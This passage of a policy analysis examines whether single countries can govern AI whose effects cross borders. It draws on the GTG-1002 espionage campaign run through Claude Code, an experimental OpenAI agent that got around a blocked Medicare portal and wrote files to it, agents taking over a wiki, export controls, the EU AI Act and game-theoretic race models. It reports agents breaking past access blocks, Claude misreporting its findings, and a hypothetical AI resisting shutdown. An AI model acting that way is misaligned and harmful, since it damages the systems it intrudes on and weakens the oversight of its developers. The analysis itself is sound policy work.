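### GTG-1002: espionage with an American model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that attackers had used it to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a handful of cases. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic named the attackers GTG-1002 and concluded "with high confidence" that they were a group sponsored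 by the Chinese state.

The human operators chose the targets and deceived Claude by posing as security professionals testing defences. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. The same number of spies could therefore attack many more organisations.

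Anthropic took ten days to establish the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, warned the organisations affected and worked with the authorities. The campaign involved at least three sets of laws, because the attackers were apparently Chinese, the provider was American and the victims were in several countries. A victim's government could improve the defences of its own agencies and companies, but had no authority over the attackers or Claude. If Anthropic identified the group correctly, the Chinese government sponsored the attack and could have prevented it. The American government had authority over the provider and could have required stricter checks on customers. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the group must have got round whatever checks there were.

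This account warrants caution. Only Anthropic could see how the attackers had used Claude, and it did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would let outsiders check who was responsible. It also sells AI for cyber defence, and it argues in the same report that such attacks make Claude's abilities crucial to defenders. But much of the report is embarrassing for the company. Its safeguards failed long enough for the campaign to begin. Claude also made the attack less effective by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries.

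State hackers broke into foreign networks long before they had AI, but AI reduced the number of skilled people an attacker needs. It also let an American company see the attack and interrupt it, which nobody could have done if the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers. Anthropic cut off the attackers' access to Claude by banning their accounts, but they still had their skills. According to the report, they relied mainly on freely available hacking software, which Claude coordinated. If open-weight models are only months behind, another group could run a similar campaign that no provider would be able to stop.

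Governments are already treating this as a general problem. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80 per cent more than before, and named hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea. The rise may partly reflect better detection, so it is weak evidence of how much AI has added to the danger.

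### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

Australia's best-known AI incident was caused by a company's model, not by a foreign government. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and which lacked some of the safeguards of its public products. One task was to use published statistics to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on certain medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the model first failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. When the portal blocked its requests, the model got around the block, opened internal files and wrote its own files to the server.

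The agent apparently did not reach anyone's medical records. The Australian government learned of the breach very slowly, as the documents that it later gave to parliament show:

- **18 June:** The agent entered the portal. It was already the early morning of 19 June in Australia.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing earlier training and tests.
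- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff noticed the email.
- **15 September:** They confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate and took the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office heard about it.
- **24 September:** Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public.

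OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after recording the breach to send its email, which came 84 days after the breach itself. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. But his own government took another nine days to pass the news from Services Australia to his office. The government's AI Safety Institute, which had opened earlier that year, also learned of the breach only on 19 September. A better agreement with the United States would not have prevented these delays within the Australian government.

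By the time a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October, the company had confirmed that its agents had obtained data, some of it non-public, from at least five Australian government websites. It had also told more than 100 organisations around the world about similar incidents. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned to give even partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email.

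Australia also had to rely on OpenAI for the facts. Services Australia had its own server logs, but OpenAI had the records of what the agent was trying to do and where else it had been. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. Later that month, IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relayed a statement from OpenAI that listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between.

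Australia could have prevented this breach with a more secure portal, and officials later discussed retiring the system. But a government cannot secure every old website against experimental agents at short notice. OpenAI could have kept this agent off the open internet or watched it more closely, and the American government could have required that. No American law obliged OpenAI even to disclose such incidents, as Fortune (2026) noted that September. According to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify its government, though both said they would welcome a duty to report.

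OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls the breach part of "an emerging global challenge". That is fair as a description of its effects, since OpenAI had to warn organisations in many places. But it is misleading about the cause, because the breach came from one company's decision about how to run its own experiments, and stopping it did not require a global effort.

In a case similar to the Medicare breach, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German website that volunteers edit and used it as a message board, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 prompted the review in which the company discovered what its agents had done in Australia. That attack is not itself an example of AI crossing a border, since Hugging Face is an American firm, according to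 The Straits Times.

### Markets and information

Some effects of AI reach other countries even when no one there uses the model or suffers an attack. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match leading American ones at a much lower cost. On 27 January investors sold shares in companies that supply the AI industry. Nvidia, the American chip designer, lost almost $600 billion in market value that day, and shares in the Dutch equipment maker ASML also fell sharply.

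No government could have prevented this without stopping a Chinese company from publishing a good product, and none had a duty to try. Economists call such an effect a pecuniary externality, one that reaches other people only through prices. Nvidia's shareholders lost money because investors expected AI to need fewer expensive chips, which would have benefited everyone who pays for AI. Such losses do not show that a market has failed. A worker who loses her job to a foreign AI service suffers real harm, but her own government can tax, retrain workers and pay benefits without another country's permission.

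Financial stability is a better reason for concern. If banks in many countries rely on the same few models, one error could make them all sell at once. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, warned in November 2024 that AI could make markets move together more and leave banks dependent on a few suppliers. This risk is plausible but much less well documented than cyberattacks.

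Information from one country can also shape chatbots' answers in another. A Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) later tested four chatbots and found that only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had covered little. The results differ partly because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was actively spreading. Both results suggest that the problem exists, but the lower figure makes it doubtful that ordinary users encounter it often.

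AI companies can reduce the problem by choosing better sources, and their home governments could press them to do so. But those governments would then be influencing what people read worldwide. A country that worries about Russian propaganda may not want the US government to decide which sources its citizens' chatbots use. It can partly reduce the problem itself by funding reliable information in its own language.

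### What stays in one place

Compute, unlike a finished model, stays under one government's authority, which covers the chips, the building and the electricity supply. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues examined about 500 AI supercomputers and found that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing power in their data and China about 15 per cent. The exact shares are uncertain, because the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total and companies have built a great deal since, but the error is unlikely to be large enough to change the overall picture.

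Chip production is concentrated in other countries. According to a 2024 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group, Taiwan had 69 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips in 2022, and South Korea had the other 31 per cent. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading AI chips that American firms design. Manufacturers need machines that only ASML makes to print the finest patterns on chips. AI chips also need fast memory, which comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American one. New factories are slowly reducing the concentration, and the same report projected that the United States would have 28 per cent of advanced capacity by 2032.

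Electricity use is less lopsided because data centres do much besides AI. The International Energy Agency estimated that the United States accounted for 45 per cent of data centres' electricity use in 2024, China for 25 per cent and Europe for 15 per cent. A large data centre is easy to find because it needs land and a grid connection, and a local authority usually has to approve both.

Advanced AI has few developers. All eight that the Future of Life Institute graded in December 2025 belong to American or Chinese companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so these figures probably understate how concentrated frontier development is.

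Researchers can move more easily than factories. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference and estimated that 57 per cent of the most elite group worked in the United States in 2022 and 12 per cent in China. Many of those in America had grown up elsewhere. If one country's rules became intolerable, some of these people would leave, but they would still need chips, power and money, and few places can supply enough of all three.

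Ownership and location can also put the same machine under two governments. If an American company trains a model in a Norwegian data centre, Norway can inspect the building and cut off its power, while the United States can give orders to the company. Information Age reports that Australian security agencies asked their government to let companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models in Australia, so that the government would gain "access and influence" over leading systems.

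This applies more to making frontier AI than to using it. Training needs a huge amount of compute in one place for weeks or months, but a finished model can answer a question with far less, and a small open-weight model runs on a laptop. A state that controls the largest data centres can therefore delay new capabilities much more effectively than it can control those already published.

### Which government could act?

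Companies in a few countries develop most frontier AI, but its effects fall largely on people elsewhere. Most governments therefore have little power over the AI they are exposed to. This makes premise 5, that one state's measures cannot contain the risks, much stronger for Australia or Kenya than for the United States. The US government could have prevented the Medicare breach by regulating a single company at home. But it could not prevent a Chinese developer from publishing a dangerous model, and the Chinese government could not make OpenAI supervise its agents.

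Concentration can help national governments act, and may also make compute useful for checking whether other states keep an agreement. The table shows who is best placed to act in each channel and what they would still miss.

| Channel | Documented case | State best placed to act | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services supplied from abroad | Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023 | The user's state, through fines or blocking, and the provider's state, through rules for the company | Determined users who disguise their location |
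| Open-weight models | A Chinese military research project built on Meta's Llama | The developer's state, before publication | Use of existing copies, and similar models published elsewhere |
| Theft and imitation | The Ding conviction, and Anthropic's accusations about distillation | The state where the original developer works | Thieves and imitators who stay abroad |
| Attackers using a foreign model | GTG-1002 | The provider's state, or the attackers' own state if it is willing | Attackers who switch to an open-weight model |
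| AI agents reaching foreign systems | The Medicare breach | The developer's state, with the victim's state responsible for its own defences | Agents that developers run in other countries |
| Shared markets and information | The fall in technology shares after DeepSeek's release, and the Pravda network | For jobs and local information, the affected state; for AI suppliers, their home state | Price changes, and propaganda published abroad |

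## How much can one country achieve alone?

Premise 5 is that one state's measures cannot contain the important risks from AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) makes a strong version of this claim, arguing that governments can effectively control externalities that cross borders only by coordinating their rules as widely as the externalities reach. One reason is that national policymakers have little ability, and often little wish, to control the effects of their decisions abroad. Another is that different national rules tend to conflict, which causes difficulties for anyone subject to several of them.

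Several governments have acted alone, with very different results, because they have different powers. The United States can give orders to most of the leading developers. The European Union, which regulates AI for 27 countries as a single market, can refuse developers access to about 450 million people. A country that makes chips or chip-making machines can refuse to sell them. Most countries have none of these powers and can only ban the finished product within their borders.

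### The home of the developers

In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company then switched both off for everyone. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Thorsten Holz, a German security researcher, who found it striking that one foreign government's order could "shut down a model overnight" for all non-US citizens. A government can therefore remove a dangerous model from every country at once if the developer is based in its territory and still runs the model as a service.

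The US government has made much less use of this power to require safety. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes the administration's policy framework of March 2026 as a four-page document that imposes no obligations, and federal testing agreements with developers are voluntary. The binding rules come from individual states:

- **California:** SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million.
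- **New York:** The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties, with a deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.
- **Illinois:** The state has a frontier safety law too. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, analysts think federal legislators drew on all three states' laws.

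California defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a foreign government's statistics portal without injuring anyone probably fits neither category.

Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft federal law in June 2026. It would require independent audits every six months and allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). It would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still in committee in September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared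 Committee this Summer*, 2026). After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The draft's threshold of $500 million in revenue would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the five American companies among the eight that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2025. The other three are Chinese. But a strict federal law could reach a larger share of some risks than of others, so counting companies is a poor way to estimate how much of the world's risk it could reach.

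The law could do the most to prevent accidents during development. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents broke into outside systems in 2026, and a federal rule on how developers test and supervise agents could have prevented many of these incidents. It could have done so even without covering Chinese companies, because their freedom to run agents carelessly does not make an American company's agents more dangerous.

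Criminals are harder to stop because they can switch models. Suppose American models are involved in 80 per cent of AI-assisted fraud, and a strict law makes those models useless for it. If three-quarters of the fraudsters who used them move to Chinese open-weight models, the law reduces AI-assisted fraud by only 20 per cent.

When a dangerous new capability appears, the law mainly provides a few months before open-weight models catch up. Those months are valuable only if programmers use them to repair the software that the capability could attack. To gain more time, the United States would need China to restrict its own developers.

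### A large market

The EU's AI Act binds foreign firms as a condition of selling in the EU, which makes it an extraterritorial rule. It applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2 Scope*). Providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

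The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the office can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the clause on penalties, allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion.

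The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered the safety and security of models, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

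The EU seems to get information sooner than a smaller country. Both companies told the Commission about their agents' attacks in July before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The briefings were reportedly voluntary, but enforcement of the EU's AI rules was about to begin. Australia, which had no such law, waited 84 days for an email about the Medicare breach. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI itself discovered that breach late.

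The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has less power over an agent that escapes during training. The Commission also relies on what companies report about themselves. Stuart Russell and other supporters of an open letter described by Uuk want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, such as those about compute use and evaluation results. The AI Office added 38 staff in the summer of 2026, but a report cited by Christoph recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

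The effect of a European rule outside Europe depends on how companies adapt to it. Some will follow it everywhere because one product is cheaper to maintain than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, and CeSIA suggests that it could be particularly strong for frontier AI. This is plausible for anything a developer does once, during training. A company that has removed dangerous biology from its training data for Europe is unlikely to pay for a second training run to put it back for everyone else. The effect is probably weaker for warning labels and age checks, which are easy to switch on in one country and leave off in another.

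Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, studied 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld at least 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in the United Kingdom, compared with their American release, according to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Meta had the highest rate, at 26 per cent of its releases in the EU. Data protection was the main regulatory obstacle, and the AI Act was too recent for the study to show much of its effect.

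Judging by these figures, the European market is usually too valuable for companies to abandon. If a company does withhold a dangerous model from Europe, Europeans cannot easily misuse it, but someone elsewhere can still use it to attack a European hospital. To prevent that, the EU needs the developer's home state to act, or a rule that the developer chooses to follow worldwide.

### A link in the chip supply chain

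Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment and software used to make them. CeSIA notes that the motives were mainly military and economic, not AI safety. Still, the controls are the best available test of whether a state can hold back frontier AI by withholding a physical input.

The controls have made good chips scarcer in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not a lack of money. But Chinese developers have stayed close behind, with their best models trailing the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. Nobody knows how small the gap would be without the controls. DeepSeek trained the model behind its January 2025 success on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version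 of the rules, so the model's success is weak evidence about the stricter version.

Smuggling has weakened export controls on AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that the median is very uncertain.

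Chinese developers have also used restricted chips without importing them. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held the data to train a model in a data centre there. According to Lau and colleagues, the US Commerce Department did not issue an interim rule on renting chips abroad until November 2026. A week later, the department put seven firms on a trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company suspected of helping to supply China.

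American policy has changed too. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. That is more than six times the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China. Even so, the controls should not be judged as if the United States had applied them consistently.

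The United States also had help. CeSIA points out that the Netherlands and Japan, which control other important parts of the supply chain, cooperate with the controls. To catch smugglers, American officials need help from the countries the chips pass through.

A smaller supplier country has less freedom to act alone. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, but it could hardly cut off the United States, because ASML makes essential parts of those machines in San Diego. China can also retaliate against export controls. In October 2025 it announced broad controls of its own on rare earths, metals that many high-technology industries need. At the end of that month, the United States and China each agreed to suspend some of their restrictions.

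Export controls may also become less effective as the target country develops substitutes. CeSIA cites American restrictions on satellite technology in the 1990s, after which the American share of the market fell from 73 to 25 per cent in a decade, although other causes may have contributed. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of a type of chipmaking machine that only ASML sells, but had not yet produced working chips with it.

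Even perfect controls would only limit how much Chinese developers can build. They would not make those developers more careful, and they give the Chinese government little reason to help with safety.

### A country that imports its AI

Italy hosts few frontier developers, and DeepSeek had little presence there in January 2025. On 28 January the Italian data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

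DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could still use it at first. DeepSeek had also published the underlying model, so Italians could run it themselves or use it through an American cloud company. Neither option required sending their data to China, which largely met the authority's privacy concern. If the authority had instead been concerned that the model helped criminals, removing the app would have achieved very little.

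Another Italian regulator, the competition authority, later had more success by negotiating. It investigated whether DeepSeek properly warned users that its answers could be false, and closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings.

That month Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to produce sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia acted on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. People could get round the Malaysian block with a virtual private network, as noted in a post from Grok's account on the social network X.

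On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothes, wherever the user was. It would also stop users from generating similar images in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February, after X had described its safeguards.

Indonesia and Malaysia deserve only part of the credit. British and Californian authorities were also investigating by 14 January, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation later that month (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). But the two governments acted within days, while a European investigation can take years, and their blocks clearly showed that X could lose users.

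A block mostly affects what people do inside the country. Indonesia's block on Grok made it harder for someone in Jakarta to abuse a classmate's photograph, but it did nothing about someone in another country who had the same picture. A block also harms the country that imposes it if that country depends on the product. Indonesians who wanted a chatbot could use one of Grok's competitors, but a government whose hospitals and banks had built their systems on a single foreign model would hesitate to block it. Such a country needs prompt warnings from developers and technical facts that it cannot gather itself. When attacks come from abroad, it also needs the states where the attackers and developers are to act.

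### Do strict rules drive developers away?

Opponents of strict AI rules often warn that companies could move their activities to places with weaker rules, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might cease operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and it opened an office in Dublin later that year. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. California then passed the milder SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

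After the American order of June 2026, the Austrian state secretary Alexander Pröll proposed a move in the other direction, bringing Anthropic's headquarters to the EU, where the rules on AI are stricter. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* judged the idea unrealistic. Still, the proposal suggests that companies might value protection from sudden government orders as well as light regulation.

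There is little direct research on whether AI developers relocate to avoid safety rules. The study of 375 models measured delays in releasing products rather than relocation. Evidence from other industries is mixed. "Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect" (2008), by Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, examined 130 American manufacturing industries and found that net imports from Canada and Mexico rose most in those whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, however, the change in net imports due to regulatory costs equalled only about a tenth of the growth in trade. Money is easier to move than factories, and "Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows" (2012), by Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma, found strong evidence that banks had transferred funds to countries with fewer regulations, especially developed countries that protected property and creditors well.

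Frontier AI resembles both industries. Its data centres are as hard to move as factories, but a developer can send its data abroad and train a model there, as the engineers who flew to Malaysia did. Companies that do not train frontier models can move even more easily. Manus, a start-up that built AI agents on other companies' models, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Safety rules are a less likely cause of these moves than American limits on chips and investment.

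A company is more likely to leave a country to avoid a rule if the rule is expensive to follow. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company that moved to avoid it would take 500 years to recover the cost of replacing a $10 billion data centre abroad. The rule is more likely to influence where the company builds its next data centre, since it has to build that somewhere anyway. Even then, $20 million a year would matter less than the price and supply of electricity. A ban on training more capable models would give the company a much stronger reason to move, because it would threaten the whole business. If developers stay in a country when its rules cost them little, that is therefore no evidence that they would stay under a ban.

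Whether companies can avoid a country's law by moving also depends on what triggers it. If the law covers only models trained in the country, companies can train elsewhere and still sell there. But if it covers every company that sells in the country, a company that moves its headquarters must still comply unless it gives up its customers there. A legislature worried about regulatory arbitrage can attach duties to sales where possible. This gives developers less reason to leave, but the law still wouldn't cover a model that is never sold in the country.

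### Defence at home

A government can also protect its citizens without influencing any developer, by making attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on a country's hospitals and 10 per cent, or 100, succeed. If foreign AI models double the number of attempts but better security cuts the success rate to 4 per cent, 80 will succeed, and the hospitals will be safer than before. If the number of attempts triples instead, 120 will succeed, and the hospitals will be worse off despite their better security.

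Governments already know many of the necessary measures, such as retiring old systems, repairing known weaknesses quickly and keeping backups that attackers cannot reach. Small countries can take these measures too. Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, keeps copies of its most important databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, although this required an agreement between the two countries.

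In biosecurity, a government can require companies that manufacture DNA to check whether customers are ordering the genes of dangerous organisms. AI can make such orders harder to recognise. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to redesign dozens of dangerous proteins and found that many of the corresponding DNA sequences passed existing screening software. After its suppliers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the sequences most likely to work. The update didn't require AI developers to cooperate. But a national screening law doesn't cover foreign manufacturers, so a terrorist abroad could order from one that doesn't screen.

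Emergency planning can limit the damage when prevention fails. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and had fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021 than expected from earlier years. It could not stop Covid-19 from spreading elsewhere, but it kept most of its people from catching the virus until they could get a vaccine. The vaccine came from abroad. The closure also separated families and badly hurt tourism. Few countries are islands that could copy this policy, but any country can stockpile protective equipment and test sewage for new pathogens.

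These measures also help against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals, so a government can justify them without believing that AI will cause a catastrophe. They don't depend on identifying the model an attacker used, so they are especially useful against the misuse of open-weight models, which no developer can withdraw.

### Which risks can one state reduce?

Premise 5 is weakest for harm from AI use within a country. Almost any state can restrict a chatbot that mishandles personal data or misleads local customers, and companies have usually made changes in these cases.

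Every state can also reduce its losses from cybercrime, but some can do more than others. Rich countries can afford better defences, and a developer's home state can also require checks on the developer's customers. No state can stop attackers abroad from using models that are already public. The home state could by itself remove much of the danger of accidents caused by a developer's own AI agents, while other states can only defend their systems and press for early warning.

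The case for international cooperation is strongest for harms that would spread from one place to the whole world, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could control. National precautions may delay a pandemic and save many lives, but they cannot prevent its release in another country. If an AI system could escape human control and resist being shut down, domestic defences such as better passwords would give a country little protection. The United States and China could each greatly reduce the chance that one of their own companies builds such a system, but neither can remove the danger from the other's companies by regulating its own.

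## Why might countries that all want safety fail to provide it separately?

The United States and China cannot regulate each other's AI companies, but both countries could be safe without an agreement if each government regulated its own companies for its own sake. Premises 4 and 5, that important risks from AI cross borders and that one state's measures cannot contain them, can therefore be true even if governments have no need to cooperate. The argument also has to assume that governments acting separately would take too few precautions. Whether they would do so depends on how burdensome the precautions are and how much of the benefit goes to the government that takes them.

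### Three cases with two states

Suppose two states host AI companies, and each can supervise its own carefully or laxly. Careful supervision has drawbacks, mainly that it delays useful products. A disaster would do 100 units of harm to each state wherever it began, so every percentage point of risk adds one unit of expected harm to each.

In Case A, each lax state adds 10 percentage points to the risk that both face, and a careful state loses 15 by taking precautions. If both are lax, the risk is 20 per cent and each expects to lose 20. If both are careful, each loses only 15. If only one is careful, it expects to lose 25, made up of 15 from its own precautions and 10 from the risk its neighbour creates, while the lax neighbour expects to lose only 10. Each state therefore expects to lose 5 less by being lax, whatever the other does. As a result, both are lax and expect to lose 20, although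 each would prefer that both were careful and lost 15.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would get shorter sentences if neither confessed than if both did. The problem in Case A is an externality. One state's precautions save each state 10, or 20 in total. They cost less than 20, but more than the 10 saved by the state paying for them. With five such states, the total saving would be 50, so the same problem would arise at any cost between 10 and 50.

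In Case B, a state loses only 8 by being careful, and everything else stays the same. Its precautions now prevent a larger loss than that, so each state is careful whatever the other does, and both lose 8. The risk still crosses the border, and neither state could contain it alone because a lax neighbour would still add 10 points, but they don't need an agreement for both to be careful.

In Case C, a state also loses 8 points by taking precautions, but one lax state is enough to create the whole 10-point risk, and a second adds nothing. This might happen with a dangerous model that companies in either state could publish. If the other state is careful, a state loses 8 points by being careful and 10 by being lax. If the other state is lax, precautions achieve nothing, so a careful state loses 18 points and a lax one still loses 10. Each state therefore wants to be careful only if it expects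 the other to be, which makes this an assurance game. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described something similar in 1755, when he imagined hunters who could catch a deer together but would each desert the group for a passing hare.

| | Loss to each if both are careful | Loss to each if both are lax | Loss to a lone careful state | Loss to a lone lax state | Likely result without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
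| Case A | 15 | 20 | 25 | 10 | Both lax |
| Case B | 8 | 20 | 18 | 10 | Both careful |
| Case C | 8 | 10 | 18 | 10 | Both careful or both lax, depending on what each expects |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement between states has to include enforcement. A promise is not enough, because each state gains 5 by breaking it, even if it is certain that the other will keep it. Any penalty above 5 would remove the incentive to break it. The economist Scott Barrett (1999), writing about international public goods, observed that the lack of a central authority prevents the good outcome if states play the game only once.

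States that deal with each other for long enough can sustain cooperation without a central authority. Suppose two states choose each year whether to be careful or lax, and each stays careful until the other is lax, then is lax permanently. A state that cheats gains 5 in the first year and loses 5 in every later year, so cheating benefits only a government that cares less than half as much about next year as about this one. The arrangement works only if each state can see what the other is doing and both survive long enough for the threat of retaliation to matter.

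In the assurance game, neither state gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, so states need reassurance rather than penalties. They may need a lot of it. With the numbers in Case C, a state should be careful only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the other will be. If there were five other states, and it thought each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being careful, it would be only 77 per cent sure that all five would be, so it would choose to be lax.

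### A race to build the first powerful AI

A state may also neglect safety because it wants to be first, even if safety costs no money. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* as a race between several teams, which could be companies or countries. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

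A team that builds a successful AI gets 1, a team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its choice alone.

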